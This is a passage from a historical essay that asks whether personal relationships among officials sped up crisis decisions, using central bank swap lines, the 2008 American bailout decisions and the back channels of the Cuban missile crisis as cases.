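On September 12 and 13, 2001, just after the attacks, King arranged a swap line with Roger Ferguson, then the Fed's vice chair. King told Sahasrabuddhe that the lines of 2007 and 2008 came about in a similar way, because "if you trust your counterpart", you can call the Fed in an emergency. But the attacks were also sudden and obvious, and the Fed meant the 2001 lines to be temporary. According to Sheets and colleagues, only the ECB used the 2001 lines, which closed after a month.

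The 2007 crisis was less clear at first. On August 9, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds. On September 18, 40 days later, Bernanke told the committee about a plan, developed in conversations with Trichet, for the ECB to auction dollars obtained through a swap. The two men were discussing a solution fairly early, but the committee did not approve the first line until December 6, another 79 days later.

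The delay had several causes. Markets improved somewhat in the fall before getting worse again in late November. Some argued that foreign central banks should use their own reserves, and others feared that a swap line would encourage reckless behavior or alarm investors. The ECB also wanted people to see the problem as American. A good relationship made these disagreements easier to discuss but didn't resolve them.

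Bernanke's friendship with King went back much further, yet the Bank of England did not get a line in December 2007. King opposed this kind of support because he thought it encouraged banks to take excessive risks. Three days after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Bank of England had one. The friendship hadn't changed, so it can't explain the different outcomes. By then the crisis had become much worse, and the existing lines gave officials a model to copy.

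The best contemporaneous evidence that ties helped comes from May 2010, three months after the swap lines expired. Trichet called Bernanke about Europe's debt crisis, and King and Shirakawa called the next day. Bernanke told the committee that day that Trichet had made "a personal appeal" and shared confidential ECB decisions. Shirakawa told Sahasrabuddhe that knowing Bernanke made it easier to ask for a line, since Japan was not yet in trouble.

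The Fed reopened the lines that month. But a "personal appeal" may mean only that the head of the ECB called personally, as anyone in that job might have done. The central banks had also used almost the same agreements until February, so the friends had little to work out.

In 2013, the Fed made its swap lines with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland permanent. By March 2020, the central bankers who had arranged the 2008 lines had left office. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair by then, came from law and private equity and had not yet managed a crisis with foreign central bank governors. Sahasrabuddhe acknowledges that Powell's relationships mattered much less because the five standing lines were already available.

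On March 19, the Fed also opened temporary lines with the nine other central banks it had helped in 2008. They included those of Mexico and Brazil but again not India's. The list stayed the same even though the governors had changed, which suggests that it had not depended mainly on who trusted whom. Friendships may still have helped decide the original list, which the Fed then followed as a precedent.

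Sheets warned in 2009 that starting from nothing would be difficult in a crisis eight or ten years later, because the staff in New York "who did all the work" might have moved to other jobs. On this view, the Fed risked losing practical knowledge as well as relationships, and a standing agreement would preserve some of that knowledge.

### What ties added

The Fed's interests and the precedents it had set largely explain which central banks received swap lines, and they explain much of the timing. Personal ties probably helped most before anyone had made a formal offer. Allen accepts that people who know each other can better judge whether a proposal's stated purpose is the real one, and whether the person making it understands the problem and has the authority to carry it out. Strangers would have to find this out during the negotiation.

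Paul Tucker of the Bank of England and Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chair after Ferguson, had this kind of relationship. They had become friends largely through meetings in Basel. On a walk to a formal dinner in South Africa, they discussed in broad terms how their central banks might act together. Tucker told Sahasrabuddhe that the talk helped prepare the way for official discussions, and several central banks announced joint measures a few weeks later. Two strangers could have had the same conversation, but each might have held back for fear that the other would leak it and upset the markets.

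Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Sahasrabuddhe that such arrangements eventually "get done" but are hard to start quickly without personal trust. This is a plausible version of the claim that relationships speed up a crisis response, and it applies best to the weeks after August 9, 2007, when Bernanke and Trichet had to work out a plan. They had one within 40 days, but no one knows how long two strangers in the same jobs would have taken.

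## Memoirs and official inquiries: the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC in 2008

Bernanke also needed agreement at home, from officials who trusted one another to very different degrees. He worked closely with Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. For some decisions, the three also needed the consent of Sheila Bair, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Bair and Geithner got on badly. If trust speeds up agreement, decisions that needed Bair's consent should have taken longer than those that didn't.

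### Four officials and their powers

Geithner had run the New York Fed since 2003. The others started in 2006: Bernanke in February, Bair in June and Paulson in July. Bair had held her job slightly longer than Paulson had held his, so being new can't explain why she was the outsider. In her memoir, she blames a difference in outlook. Banking Exchange's *Book Review* quotes her as writing that Paulson and Bernanke understood she was doing her job, but that Geithner "just couldn't see things from my point of view".

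Officials' legal powers determined whose help they needed. In "unusual and exigent" circumstances, the Fed's board in Washington could approve loans to almost any company that offered satisfactory collateral. But until October 2008, neither the Fed nor the Treasury could inject capital into an investment bank or guarantee its debts.

The FDIC normally had to deal with a failing bank in the way that cost its insurance fund least, even if some creditors lost money. The law allowed an exception when a failure threatened the whole financial system. According to the FDIC's *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program*, the exception needed two-thirds votes of both the FDIC's board and the Fed's, and then a decision by the Treasury secretary in consultation with the president. So Bair's board could block the exception whether or not Geithner trusted her.

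### Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG

On Friday, March 14, 2008, the Fed's board authorized a loan to keep the investment bank Bear Stearns open over the weekend. By Sunday, JPMorgan Chase had agreed to buy it. According to *Too Big to Fail*, testimony by the New York Fed's general counsel (Baxter, 2010), the sale was possible because the New York Fed lent about $29 billion against Bear's hard-to-sell assets and JPMorgan guaranteed Bear's trades until the merger closed.

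Most observers expected Lehman Brothers to be next, so officials had six months to prepare. They made slow progress. In August, staff at the Fed and the Treasury wanted details of Lehman's derivatives contracts, but feared that asking for them would alarm the market. On September 5, they were still arranging to write a "playbook" for the failure of an investment bank. The next week's events made these efforts moot, according to *September 2008*, a chapter in the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

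The best record of who called whom is the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010), which draws on emails, interviews and Paulson's memoir. On Tuesday, September 9, Lehman's shares fell 45 percent after a Korean bank ended talks about investing. At 5 pm, Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner discussed a possible bankruptcy on a call with Christopher Cox, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Geithner called Bernanke again at 9 pm, and the two of them spoke with Paulson for an hour the next morning. On Friday, Paulson had breakfast with Bernanke and then left for New York to join Geithner. Bernanke stayed in Washington in case the Fed's board had to vote on an emergency loan.

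The three men used their ties, but their jobs would have put them on the same calls even if they had disliked one another. Their close contact didn't keep their staff informed. On Tuesday, Paulson's chief of staff wrote that he couldn't "stomach us bailing out lehman". Two days later, a White House aide told a Treasury official to "get ready for the Lehman bailout". On Friday night, a senior Fed economist who had been planning for Lehman's failure since the summer wrote, "I'm forced to guess why plans have changed."

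On Friday evening, Paulson asked the heads of the big Wall Street banks to finance Lehman's worst assets so that another bank could buy the rest. The New York Fed had a model for this from 1998, when it brought together 14 firms that put $3.6 billion into the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. This time, the banks had largely agreed by Sunday morning, but the only remaining buyer, the British bank Barclays, could not complete the purchase. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15.

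The insurance company AIG had told the New York Fed on Friday that it might run out of cash in five to ten days. When Citigroup's chief executive asked that evening whether the bankers would discuss AIG too, Geithner replied, "Let's focus on Lehman." On Tuesday, September 16, the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

Within six months, Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner helped Bear Stearns and AIG but not Lehman. Their relationships with one another can't explain the difference. Bear Stearns had a buyer that could guarantee its trades, and Baxter says AIG had enough collateral for a loan. Lehman had no such buyer, and people still dispute whether it had enough collateral.

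### The calls between New York and London

American officials had no trouble reaching their British counterparts about Barclays. On September 11, Geithner told Callum McCarthy, the chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British banks, about the planned rescue. The same day, New York Fed staff had a list of foreign regulators to contact (Muccia 2008). It named McCarthy, as well as the FSA's chief executive and the official who dealt with Lehman, and it gave that official's phone number and email address, so someone who had never met her could have contacted her.

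The deal failed over the guarantee of Lehman's trades. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee them, as JPMorgan had for Bear Stearns, but British rules required Barclays to get its shareholders' approval first. Baxter testified that a vote would have taken "days, if not weeks or months". The FSA could have waived the rule but said this would be unprecedented, and McCarthy wanted the New York Fed to provide the guarantee instead. Baxter said the New York Fed had no legal power to give an unlimited guarantee without collateral.

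Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, also had a political objection. He later said he had vetoed the deal because British taxpayers would in effect have been underwriting an American bank. His last conversation with Paulson that weekend didn't change his mind. Darling calls it "good natured" in Channel 4 News' *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers*, though another source describes Paulson as "huffing and puffing".

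Closer working ties might have exposed the problem sooner. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas 2010), prepared for the bankruptcy court, shows that a New York Fed plan of Wednesday, September 10 listed shareholder approval and foreign regulators' consent as open issues. But at 7:12 pm New York time on Saturday, Barclays' chief executive wrote in an email that the need for shareholder consent was a "big obstacle" that had just come up (Varley 2008). If lawyers in New York and London had been in regular contact, one of them might have raised the issue on Wednesday. That would have given officials three more days, but they would still have needed a British waiver or an American guarantee.

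The Americans also sent mixed messages about public money. Valukas reports that on Friday, Paulson told Darling that the New York Fed might give Barclays "regulatory assistance". That evening, Paulson told the Wall Street executives that the government would not contribute any money. New York Fed officials had taken this position partly as a bargaining strategy, and Cox thought that most of the executives saw it as one. Paulson had run Goldman Sachs until 2006, so the executives knew him, but this didn't help them tell that he meant it.

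### Washington Mutual and Wachovia

The FDIC took over Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, on September 25 and sold it to JPMorgan. The agency didn't use the exception for threats to the financial system, so Bair didn't need Geithner's agreement, and their poor relationship could do little to delay the sale.

The agencies did have to agree about Wachovia, one of the country's largest banks. Citigroup wanted to buy it with the FDIC's help, which meant using the exception for the first time. The journalist David Wessel writes in a book excerpt published by VPM (2009) that Bernanke and Geithner "pressured" the FDIC on a Sunday in late September to support the purchase. The agencies announced the deal the next morning, September 29, so Bair's poor relationship with Geithner didn't stop them from agreeing over a weekend.

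On October 3, Wells Fargo offered to buy Wachovia without help from the FDIC, and Citigroup lost the deal. Bair wrote in her memoir that she had "helped facilitate" Wells Fargo's purchase, according to The Investments Blog (2012). She also had little confidence in Citigroup's chief executive, Vikram Pandit. Tully (2012), in *Sheila Bair*, writes that she was appalled that a hedge fund manager had been chosen to rescue such a large bank. Her doubts about Citigroup may have made her more willing to welcome a rival bid. But the new bid removed a risk to the FDIC's insurance fund, so anyone in her job would have had good reason to prefer it.

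### The guarantee of bank debt

In early October, Paulson called Bair to a meeting at his office without telling her why. According to Insurance Journal (2012), she found other top regulators waiting with a plan for the FDIC to guarantee the debts of the whole banking system, and a script for her to read to the press. In her memoir, she calls this "an ambush" and blames Geithner. HuffPost reports that Geithner had proposed in June that the government seek the power to guarantee all bank debt, which gives her suspicion some support.

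According to the FDIC's history, the agencies debated the guarantee for about ten days, mostly over the weekend of October 11 and 12. They had settled its main terms by October 13 and announced it the next day. If Bair had read out the script, they could have announced it about a week earlier, which mattered because banks had almost stopped lending to one another by October 9.

However, distrust didn't cause all the delay. Officials first had to work out who could legally guarantee the debt. They thought Congress would refuse more money and the Fed lacked the power to give a guarantee, which left the FDIC. The finance ministers of seven large economies didn't publish a joint plan to restore banks' access to funding until October 10, and the American agencies reached agreement three days later.

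The officials also disagreed about several terms:

- They limited the guarantee to new debt. Guaranteeing existing debt would have created a much larger liability and might have given investors who already held it a windfall.
- They covered the parent companies of banks, but the FDIC would decide case by case whether to cover the parents' other subsidiaries.
- They charged banks a fee that the FDIC's history calls "low but meaningful".
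- They dropped an early proposal that creditors should lose 10 percent of what they were owed on a guaranteed bond if the bank defaulted.

Bair's agency also gained the unlimited guarantee it had wanted for weeks, covering the accounts that businesses use for payrolls and bills. Insurance Journal credits Bair with narrowing the original plan. But protecting the insurance fund was her job, so an FDIC chair who got on well with Geithner might have raised the same objections. The other officials also had a reason to listen because the law required two-thirds votes.

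The argument probably improved the guarantee. At its peak, the guarantee covered almost $350 billion of debt, and banks paid far more in fees than the program lost. Low losses don't prove that the narrower plan was better, since the Treasury was putting capital into banks at the same time. But a guarantee limited to new debt still helped banks borrow, without rewarding investors for loans they had already made.

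The table shows how long each decision took:

| Decision | Needed Bair's agency? | Dates in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns rescue | No | March 14–16 |
| Attempted Lehman rescue | No | September 9–14 |
| AIG loan | No | September 12–16 |
| Wachovia's sale to Citigroup | Yes | About one weekend, to September 29 |
| Bank debt guarantee | Yes | About ten days, to October 13 |

The guarantee took the longest, but it covered thousands of banks and was new to the FDIC, while the other decisions each concerned one company. The agreement on Wachovia was among the quickest, even though it needed Bair's consent. Deadlines probably mattered more than trust, because officials wanted to decide what to do with a failing company before markets reopened on Monday.

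### Where the accounts conflict

Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson later wrote a joint account of the crisis, *Firefighting*, so agreement among them counts as one source rather than three. The FDIC's history isn't fully independent either, because its passage on the disputed terms relies on the memoirs of Bair, Geithner and Bernanke. It also doesn't attribute the arguments to individuals, so it doesn't show how much of the final guarantee was due to Bair. Drafts and emails from early October would be better evidence.

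The sources disagree most sharply over whether the Fed could legally have saved Lehman. In 2010, Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the Fed could have done so only "by breaking the law". The economist Laurence Ball concluded that Lehman had "ample collateral" for a loan (Money and Banking 2018). The commission's majority found that officials had decided against a rescue for several reasons, including fear of the political reaction, and had cited a lack of legal authority only afterward.

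Documents from the time partly support the majority. In July, the Treasury's general counsel wrote that the Fed had "plenty of legal authority to provide liquidity". In its plan of September 10, the New York Fed raised no concern about its legal power to help finance a rescue. Days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that investors had had time to prepare, and did not mention the legal obstacle he later described. The Fed gave the commission no written analysis showing that Lehman lacked collateral.

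But the power to lend would not have been enough if Lehman needed capital or an unlimited guarantee. On Sunday afternoon, Bernanke wrote to a colleague that, as he understood it, about $12 billion from private firms and loans from the Fed had not been enough to save Lehman. The email shows that he already believed Lehman was short of capital before he had to defend the decision, but it doesn't show whether he was right.

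Contemporary documents can also correct what officials remembered about Barclays. Baxter told Valukas that the New York Fed did not learn of the problem with the guarantee until "late" on Sunday. But CNNMoney (2008) reported that by about 9:45 that morning Paulson had told Lehman's president the deal was off. The FSA says that McCarthy had warned Geithner of "significant issues" with any Barclays proposal on Saturday evening. The email from Barclays' chief executive shows that the bank knew about the shareholder rule by then, but it does not show when anyone explained the rule to the New York Fed.

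Four of the commission's ten members dissented. Three of them complained, in a statement published by Hennessey (2011), that the majority's report was "more an account of bad events than a focused explanation". Their criticism is a reason for caution about the majority's view of what caused the crisis, but it matters less for establishing who called whom. The fourth, Wallison (2011), objected in a separate *Dissenting Statement* that Congress had passed new financial laws without waiting for the commission's findings.

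American Banker's *Fed Officials Found Crisis Tools Lacking, 2008 Record Shows* reports that the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, Bernanke told colleagues it would be ideal to have "in place before the crisis begins a well-developed structure" for deciding when and on what terms the government would step in. He already had colleagues he trusted and could reach within the hour, but they had spent the weekend working out what they were allowed to do.

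## Archives and tapes: Soviet–American back channels in the Cuban missile crisis

The officials who met over those weekends in 2008 all worked for one government. In October 1962, American and Soviet officials exchanged private messages while their governments prepared for a possible nuclear war. Historians can check these messages unusually well because President John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings and Russian archives later released Soviet cables and notes.

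On October 16, Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. On October 22, he announced a naval blockade of the island. On October 26, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately suggested resolving the crisis in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. The next day, he publicly added the condition that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. That same day, a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba, killing the pilot. That evening, the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On October 28, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

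In June 2017, during a controversy over Jared Kushner's attempt to open a back channel to Moscow, two writers drew opposite lessons from this history. Evan Thomas, a journalist and biographer of Robert Kennedy, wrote an op-ed titled *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia*, in which he saw dangers in such contacts but also "the potential for breakthrough in a crisis" (Thomas 2017). Philip Zelikow, a historian who had co-edited transcripts of President Kennedy's tapes, replied in The American Interest that the record "offers more warnings than encouragement".

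### Robert Kennedy and Georgi Bolshakov

Georgi Bolshakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington as a press attaché. The American reporter Frank Holeman befriended him in 1951 and introduced him to Robert Kennedy in May 1961 (Usdin, *Diplomatic Back Channels Were Once Seen as a Good Thing*, 2018). Bolshakov and Kennedy had therefore known each other for about 17 months when the crisis began. Usdin says they met more than 40 times, while *Kushner's Curious Plan for a Back Channel* (Government Executive, 2017) puts the number at almost three dozen. Nobody knows the exact number, because Robert Kennedy left most of the meetings off his official calendar and took no notes. President Kennedy knew about the channel and used it himself.

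The back channel produced at least one quick result. In June 1962, Bolshakov passed on a private appeal from Khrushchev for the United States to withdraw about 5,000 troops from Thailand. Robert Kennedy later said that his brother withdrew them within 24 hours.

The channel also helped the Soviet Union deceive the Kennedys. In August 1962, the president told Bolshakov that he had ordered the military to stop inspecting Cuba-bound Soviet ships from the air, and Bolshakov flew to Moscow the next day to tell Khrushchev. Bolshakov also assured Robert Kennedy that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. According to Thomas's biography, as Government Executive reports it, the Kremlin had kept the truth from Bolshakov so that he would mislead Kennedy. Robert Kennedy could therefore have been right that his friend was sincere and still have been misled.

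But Soviet officials told the same lie through official channels. Dobrynin gave Robert Kennedy a similar assurance in early September, the Soviet news agency published one on September 11, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko repeated it to the president at the White House. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, that American intelligence agencies also advised the president four times in 1962 that the Soviet Union would not put offensive weapons in Cuba (Kennedy 1969). We therefore can't tell how much Bolshakov's friendship added to the deception.

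On October 23, the day after the president announced the blockade, Robert Kennedy used the channel again, but two journalists met Bolshakov in his place. According to the historian Mark White, the columnist Charles Bartlett told Bolshakov that the administration was angry and wanted to avoid an invasion. Holeman, the other journalist, said that people in the Justice Department were interested in a trade in which the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey and Italy and the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba. White thinks Robert Kennedy may well have sent Holeman, but can't rule out that someone else in the department did.

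### Did the October 23 messages make October 27 worse?

Zelikow argues that this contact nearly caused a disaster. Citing Bolshakov's reports to Moscow, he says that both journalists floated the trade, probably at Robert Kennedy's suggestion, and that the president had not authorized it. The day before, the president had told Secretary of State Dean Rusk he would negotiate about the Jupiters only after the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles. On the evening of October 23, the president taped a conversation in which Robert Kennedy told him about the day's contacts but didn't mention a trade. Zelikow thinks Bolshakov's report, along with a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann suggesting the same trade, probably did much to persuade Khrushchev to demand it publicly on October 27.

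The tape is good evidence that the president had not approved the offer, though the brothers also talked without being recorded. It is less clear that the offer came from Robert Kennedy. On October 27, he argued on tape against even considering a trade over Turkey, because it would spoil the chance of settling on Khrushchev's earlier terms. He could have changed his mind in four days, or the journalists could have misreported what he told them.

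The Soviet records don't settle whether the messages influenced Khrushchev. On October 25, he told the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the Soviet Union might have to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to attack Cuba. The notes of that meeting, *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1962), contain nothing about Turkey, although the journalists had met Bolshakov two days earlier. The demand about Turkey first appears in the October 27 notes, *Presidium Protocol 62* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1962), in which Khrushchev said that if the United States also gave up its bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "then we will end up victorious".

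Nobody in those notes mentions Bolshakov or Lippmann. Khrushchev also named Pakistan, where Holeman had named Italy, so he was not simply repeating what he had heard. He told his colleagues that the Americans seemed to have thought better of attacking Cuba, which would have been reason enough to demand more. But the notes are so brief that Bolshakov's report could have given him the idea without being mentioned.

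The tapes partly support Zelikow's claim that the demand made October 27 more dangerous. Kennedy feared that Khrushchev could "hang us up for three days while he goes on with the work" on the missile sites. But Kennedy also said that any rational person would see the proposal as "a very fair trade". The historian Sheldon Stern shows in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe* that Kennedy spent the day defending it against almost all his advisers. If the journalists did give Khrushchev the idea, they contributed to both the danger that day and the terms both sides eventually accepted.

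### John Scali and Aleksandr Feklisov

Aleksandr Feklisov ran the Washington station of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service. In 1961, he invited John Scali, an ABC News reporter, to lunch, supposedly to practice his English. Scali told the FBI, which encouraged him to go and questioned him after each lunch. By October 1962 they had been meeting for over a year, but each man treated the other mainly as a source.

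On October 26, Scali and Feklisov had lunch at the Occidental Restaurant. Scali told the State Department afterward that Feklisov had proposed a settlement in which the Soviet Union would dismantle its bases under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Rusk took this as the first concrete offer from Moscow. With the president's approval, he gave Scali a reply to deliver that evening, saying there were "real possibilities" in the proposal.

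At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Feklisov denied that the Kremlin had sent him and said that Scali had come up with the plan. Scali, who was there, disputed this. Fursenko and Naftali (1995) checked both stories in *Using KGB Documents* and found that neither was entirely accurate. In the cable he sent on the night of October 26, Feklisov had to explain to his headquarters who Scali was, which he would hardly have needed to do if Moscow had chosen Scali as its messenger. The cable attributes the plan to Scali, but it also contradicts Feklisov's claim in his memoirs that they did not discuss any settlement at lunch.

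Fursenko and Naftali suspect the two frightened men hit on a formula that the UN secretary-general, U Thant, and others had been suggesting since October 24. They doubt anyone will ever establish which of the two said it first.

The channel had no effect in Moscow because Feklisov waited until after the second meeting to report the first, and the KGB chairman kept the cable in his office for four hours. By the time the Foreign Ministry received it, Khrushchev had already sent his letter about Turkey. Usdin blames part of the delay on Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, saying he would not let the KGB bypass his negotiations.

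In Washington, however, Scali's report changed how officials understood Khrushchev's private letter of October 26. According to an official State Department text, Khrushchev had offered to stop shipping arms to Cuba and said that Soviet "military specialists" would no longer be needed there if the United States promised not to invade. He did not clearly offer to remove the missiles, but Kennedy and his advisers read the letter together with Scali's report and concluded that he was offering to remove them.

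The Americans had treated an intelligence officer's lunch conversation as an offer from his government. This mistake did little harm because the terms happened to match what Khrushchev was considering, although the Americans did not know that. On October 25, he had suggested dismantling the missiles under UN inspection in return for a promise to leave Cuba alone, according to a second set of notes, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962).

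### Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin

Robert Kennedy's relationship with Ambassador Dobrynin, who had only recently arrived in Washington, was newer and much less friendly than his relationship with Bolshakov. In *New Evidence on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hershberg reports that Dobrynin's early cables described Kennedy as a hard-liner and a "hot-head". Some of their earlier meetings had turned into shouting matches.

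On the evening of October 23, Robert Kennedy visited Dobrynin at the Soviet embassy. He claimed to have come on his own initiative, but in his *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962), written the next day, he said he had made his points "as you suggested". Both men reported that Kennedy complained angrily about Soviet deception, and neither mentioned an offer about the Jupiter missiles.

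Dobrynin asked why the president had not raised the matter through their confidential channel before announcing a blockade. Robert Kennedy replied that there would have been no point, since even the ambassador didn't seem to know the missiles were there. White says that Khrushchev had indeed not told Dobrynin.

Still, Dobrynin suggested in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962) that Khrushchev send his private thoughts to the president through Robert Kennedy. Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy had met before the crisis, but they worked out how to use each other while it was under way.

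On October 27, after hours of argument, the president called eight advisers, including his brother Robert, into the Oval Office to decide what Robert should tell Dobrynin. Nobody recorded this meeting. According to the participants, Rusk proposed that the president privately promise to remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over, provided Moscow kept the promise secret.

Kennedy met Dobrynin at the Justice Department at 7:45 that evening. Dobrynin's cable about the meeting, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, is the best record of what they said. Kennedy warned that the generals wanted to return fire if anyone shot at another American plane, and that the fighting could quickly lead to a war that would kill millions. He offered to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if work on the missile bases stopped and the missiles became unusable under international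 inspection.

Dobrynin asked, "And what about Turkey?" Kennedy said the president saw no great difficulty, but would need four to five months and could say nothing publicly, because that would divide NATO. He said only two or three people besides the brothers knew about this part of the offer. In fact, seven others had been in the Oval Office when it was discussed. He asked for an answer by the next day, and called this a request, not an ultimatum.

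Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein make the best case for this channel in *We All Lost the Cold War*, which the National Security Archive quotes alongside the cable. They argue that threats alone might have failed, and that Robert Kennedy gave Khrushchev a reason to cooperate and made withdrawing less humiliating by admitting how much pressure the president was under and offering a secret concession. Zelikow thinks the main message was instead that the United States was about to attack. Dobrynin's cable contains both the warning and the concession, so it can't show which mattered more to Khrushchev.

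Khrushchev tried to put the private understanding in writing, but on October 30 Robert Kennedy returned the letter to Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's report that day, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" but feared that the letter might one day surface and ruin his political career. He pointed out that the president had kept another promise made only orally, to withdraw troops from Thailand. Bolshakov had carried the request for that withdrawal, so the older back channel had produced a kept promise that Kennedy could cite.

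On November 1, Gromyko told the Soviet negotiators at the United Nations not to mention Turkey under any circumstances, because Washington and Moscow were dealing with it directly. The favorable reading is right that a private channel let the two governments keep their most awkward concession out of the public talks, which a letter or a speech could not have done.

### How *Thirteen Days* hid the understanding

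For more than 26 years, American officials publicly denied any deal. Hours after Khrushchev backed down, the president phoned his three living predecessors and told them he had not agreed to a trade over Turkey. Later that year, a Saturday Evening Post article credited Robert Kennedy with the idea of answering Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. One of its two writers was Bartlett, who had carried Robert Kennedy's message to Bolshakov.

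Robert Kennedy repeated this story in *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, a year after his assassination. There he tells Dobrynin that there could be "no quid pro quo" for the Jupiters, but that they would be gone soon after the crisis anyway. Theodore Sorensen, the president's former speechwriter, had edited the manuscript without taking credit. At the Moscow conference in 1989, after prodding from Dobrynin, Sorensen made what he called a confession. He said that Robert Kennedy's diaries had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, and that he had cut those passages because the deal was still secret. Dobrynin's cable, which appeared in English in 1994, supported his admission.

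The tapes also contradict the book's account of who proposed the response to the two letters. According to White, several other advisers had suggested answering the first letter before Robert Kennedy spoke at that morning's meeting. Stern writes in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth* that the presidential aide Kenneth O'Donnell, after reading the book's manuscript, remarked that he had thought John Kennedy was president during the crisis. Robert Kennedy replied that he was the one running for office, not his brother.

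Both sides behaved as if they had made an agreement. Robert Kennedy promised a specific action within a set time, on condition that the Soviet side kept quiet, and confirmed the promise three days later. Some of the participants still wouldn't call it a deal. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that Robert Kennedy had given only an assurance about what the president already intended to do, and Zelikow agrees that it was "not quite the same" as a trade.

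Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes how this secrecy misled later American leaders. They drew lessons from a version of the crisis in which toughness alone had worked, which arguably led them to rely more on force and less on negotiation.

### When Khrushchev decided

Zelikow's most damaging claim is that Khrushchev had already decided to give in before he heard from Dobrynin. The notes of the Presidium's October 28 meeting, published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), mostly support this. Near the start, Khrushchev says, "We agree to dismantle the missile installations," and begins dictating a letter to Kennedy. Dobrynin's message comes up only in a later part of the notes, marked as a continuation, where several of the generals are no longer listed as present.

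The notes don't record the time of either discussion, and their numbered items are out of order, so they don't quite prove that Khrushchev decided first. But since October 25 he had been willing to trade the missiles for a promise about Cuba. Lebow and Stein wrote before the notes emerged, so they could not take any of this into account.

If Zelikow is right, Khrushchev dropped his demand about Turkey before he knew that Kennedy would meet it, so the secret concession was not the reason he backed down. Khrushchev later called the American pledge "symbolic" because the Jupiters were already obsolete, though he had cared enough to try to get it in writing. Zelikow accepts that Dobrynin's report, especially its warning of war, strengthened the decision and made Moscow hurry.

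In the last two days of the crisis, private messages repeatedly arrived too late to influence the decisions they concerned:

| Message | When it arrived | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Feklisov's first report on Scali | At the Foreign Ministry on the evening of October 27, Moscow time | Khrushchev had sent his letter about Turkey |
| Dobrynin's report on Robert Kennedy | In Moscow on October 28 | Khrushchev had probably decided to remove the missiles |
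| Feklisov's report on his October 27 meeting with Scali | At the Foreign Ministry at 7 pm on October 28, Moscow time | Khrushchev had publicly accepted Kennedy's terms |
| Khrushchev's reply through Dobrynin | In Washington on October 28 | Moscow radio had broadcast his answer an hour and a half earlier |

In his *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* (1962), Dobrynin blamed the last delay on the telegraph station. More trust between him and Robert Kennedy would not have made messages arrive faster, but the hotline the two governments set up in 1963 might have.

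Rusk said some 25 years later that he and Kennedy had prepared a backup plan on the night of October 27. If the talks failed, Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, would ask U Thant to propose a public trade of the missiles in Cuba and Turkey, which Kennedy could then accept. We have only Rusk's word for this, and on October 29 Kennedy was taped telling military leaders that he had decided that same night to bomb Cuba the following Tuesday. He may have been humoring them, or he may not have decided what to do. If the backup plan was real, Dobrynin was the best route to an agreement but not the only one.

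### Friend or ambassador?

At the most dangerous moment of the crisis, Robert Kennedy called the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, rather than Bolshakov, his Soviet friend in Washington. He did so even though he had accused Dobrynin four days earlier of misleading him. Bolshakov had been wrong about the missiles and could not speak for his government. An ambassador could formally receive an offer and report it to the Foreign Ministry, so Zelikow calls the meeting with Dobrynin the "front channel". That term goes a little too far, since the two men agreed to keep the most important part of the meeting from most of their colleagues. Still, Kennedy would probably have called whoever was ambassador.

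An attorney general normally has no role in nuclear diplomacy, but Robert Kennedy was the president's brother. Dobrynin told Moscow that Kennedy had gone straight from their meeting to the president, with whom he was spending almost all his time. The brothers' relationship was the personal tie that mattered most that night, because it assured Dobrynin that he was hearing from the president.

Their earlier meetings did help Dobrynin in one way. He reported that Kennedy was very upset and that he had "never seen him like this before". Kennedy hardly mentioned the deception and didn't pick fights, "as he usually does", but kept returning to how little time was left. A stranger could have passed on the same words but would not have known that Kennedy's behavior was unusual. Dobrynin knew because he had argued with Kennedy before, which did not require them to be friends.

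## The record of crisis hotlines compared with personal contacts

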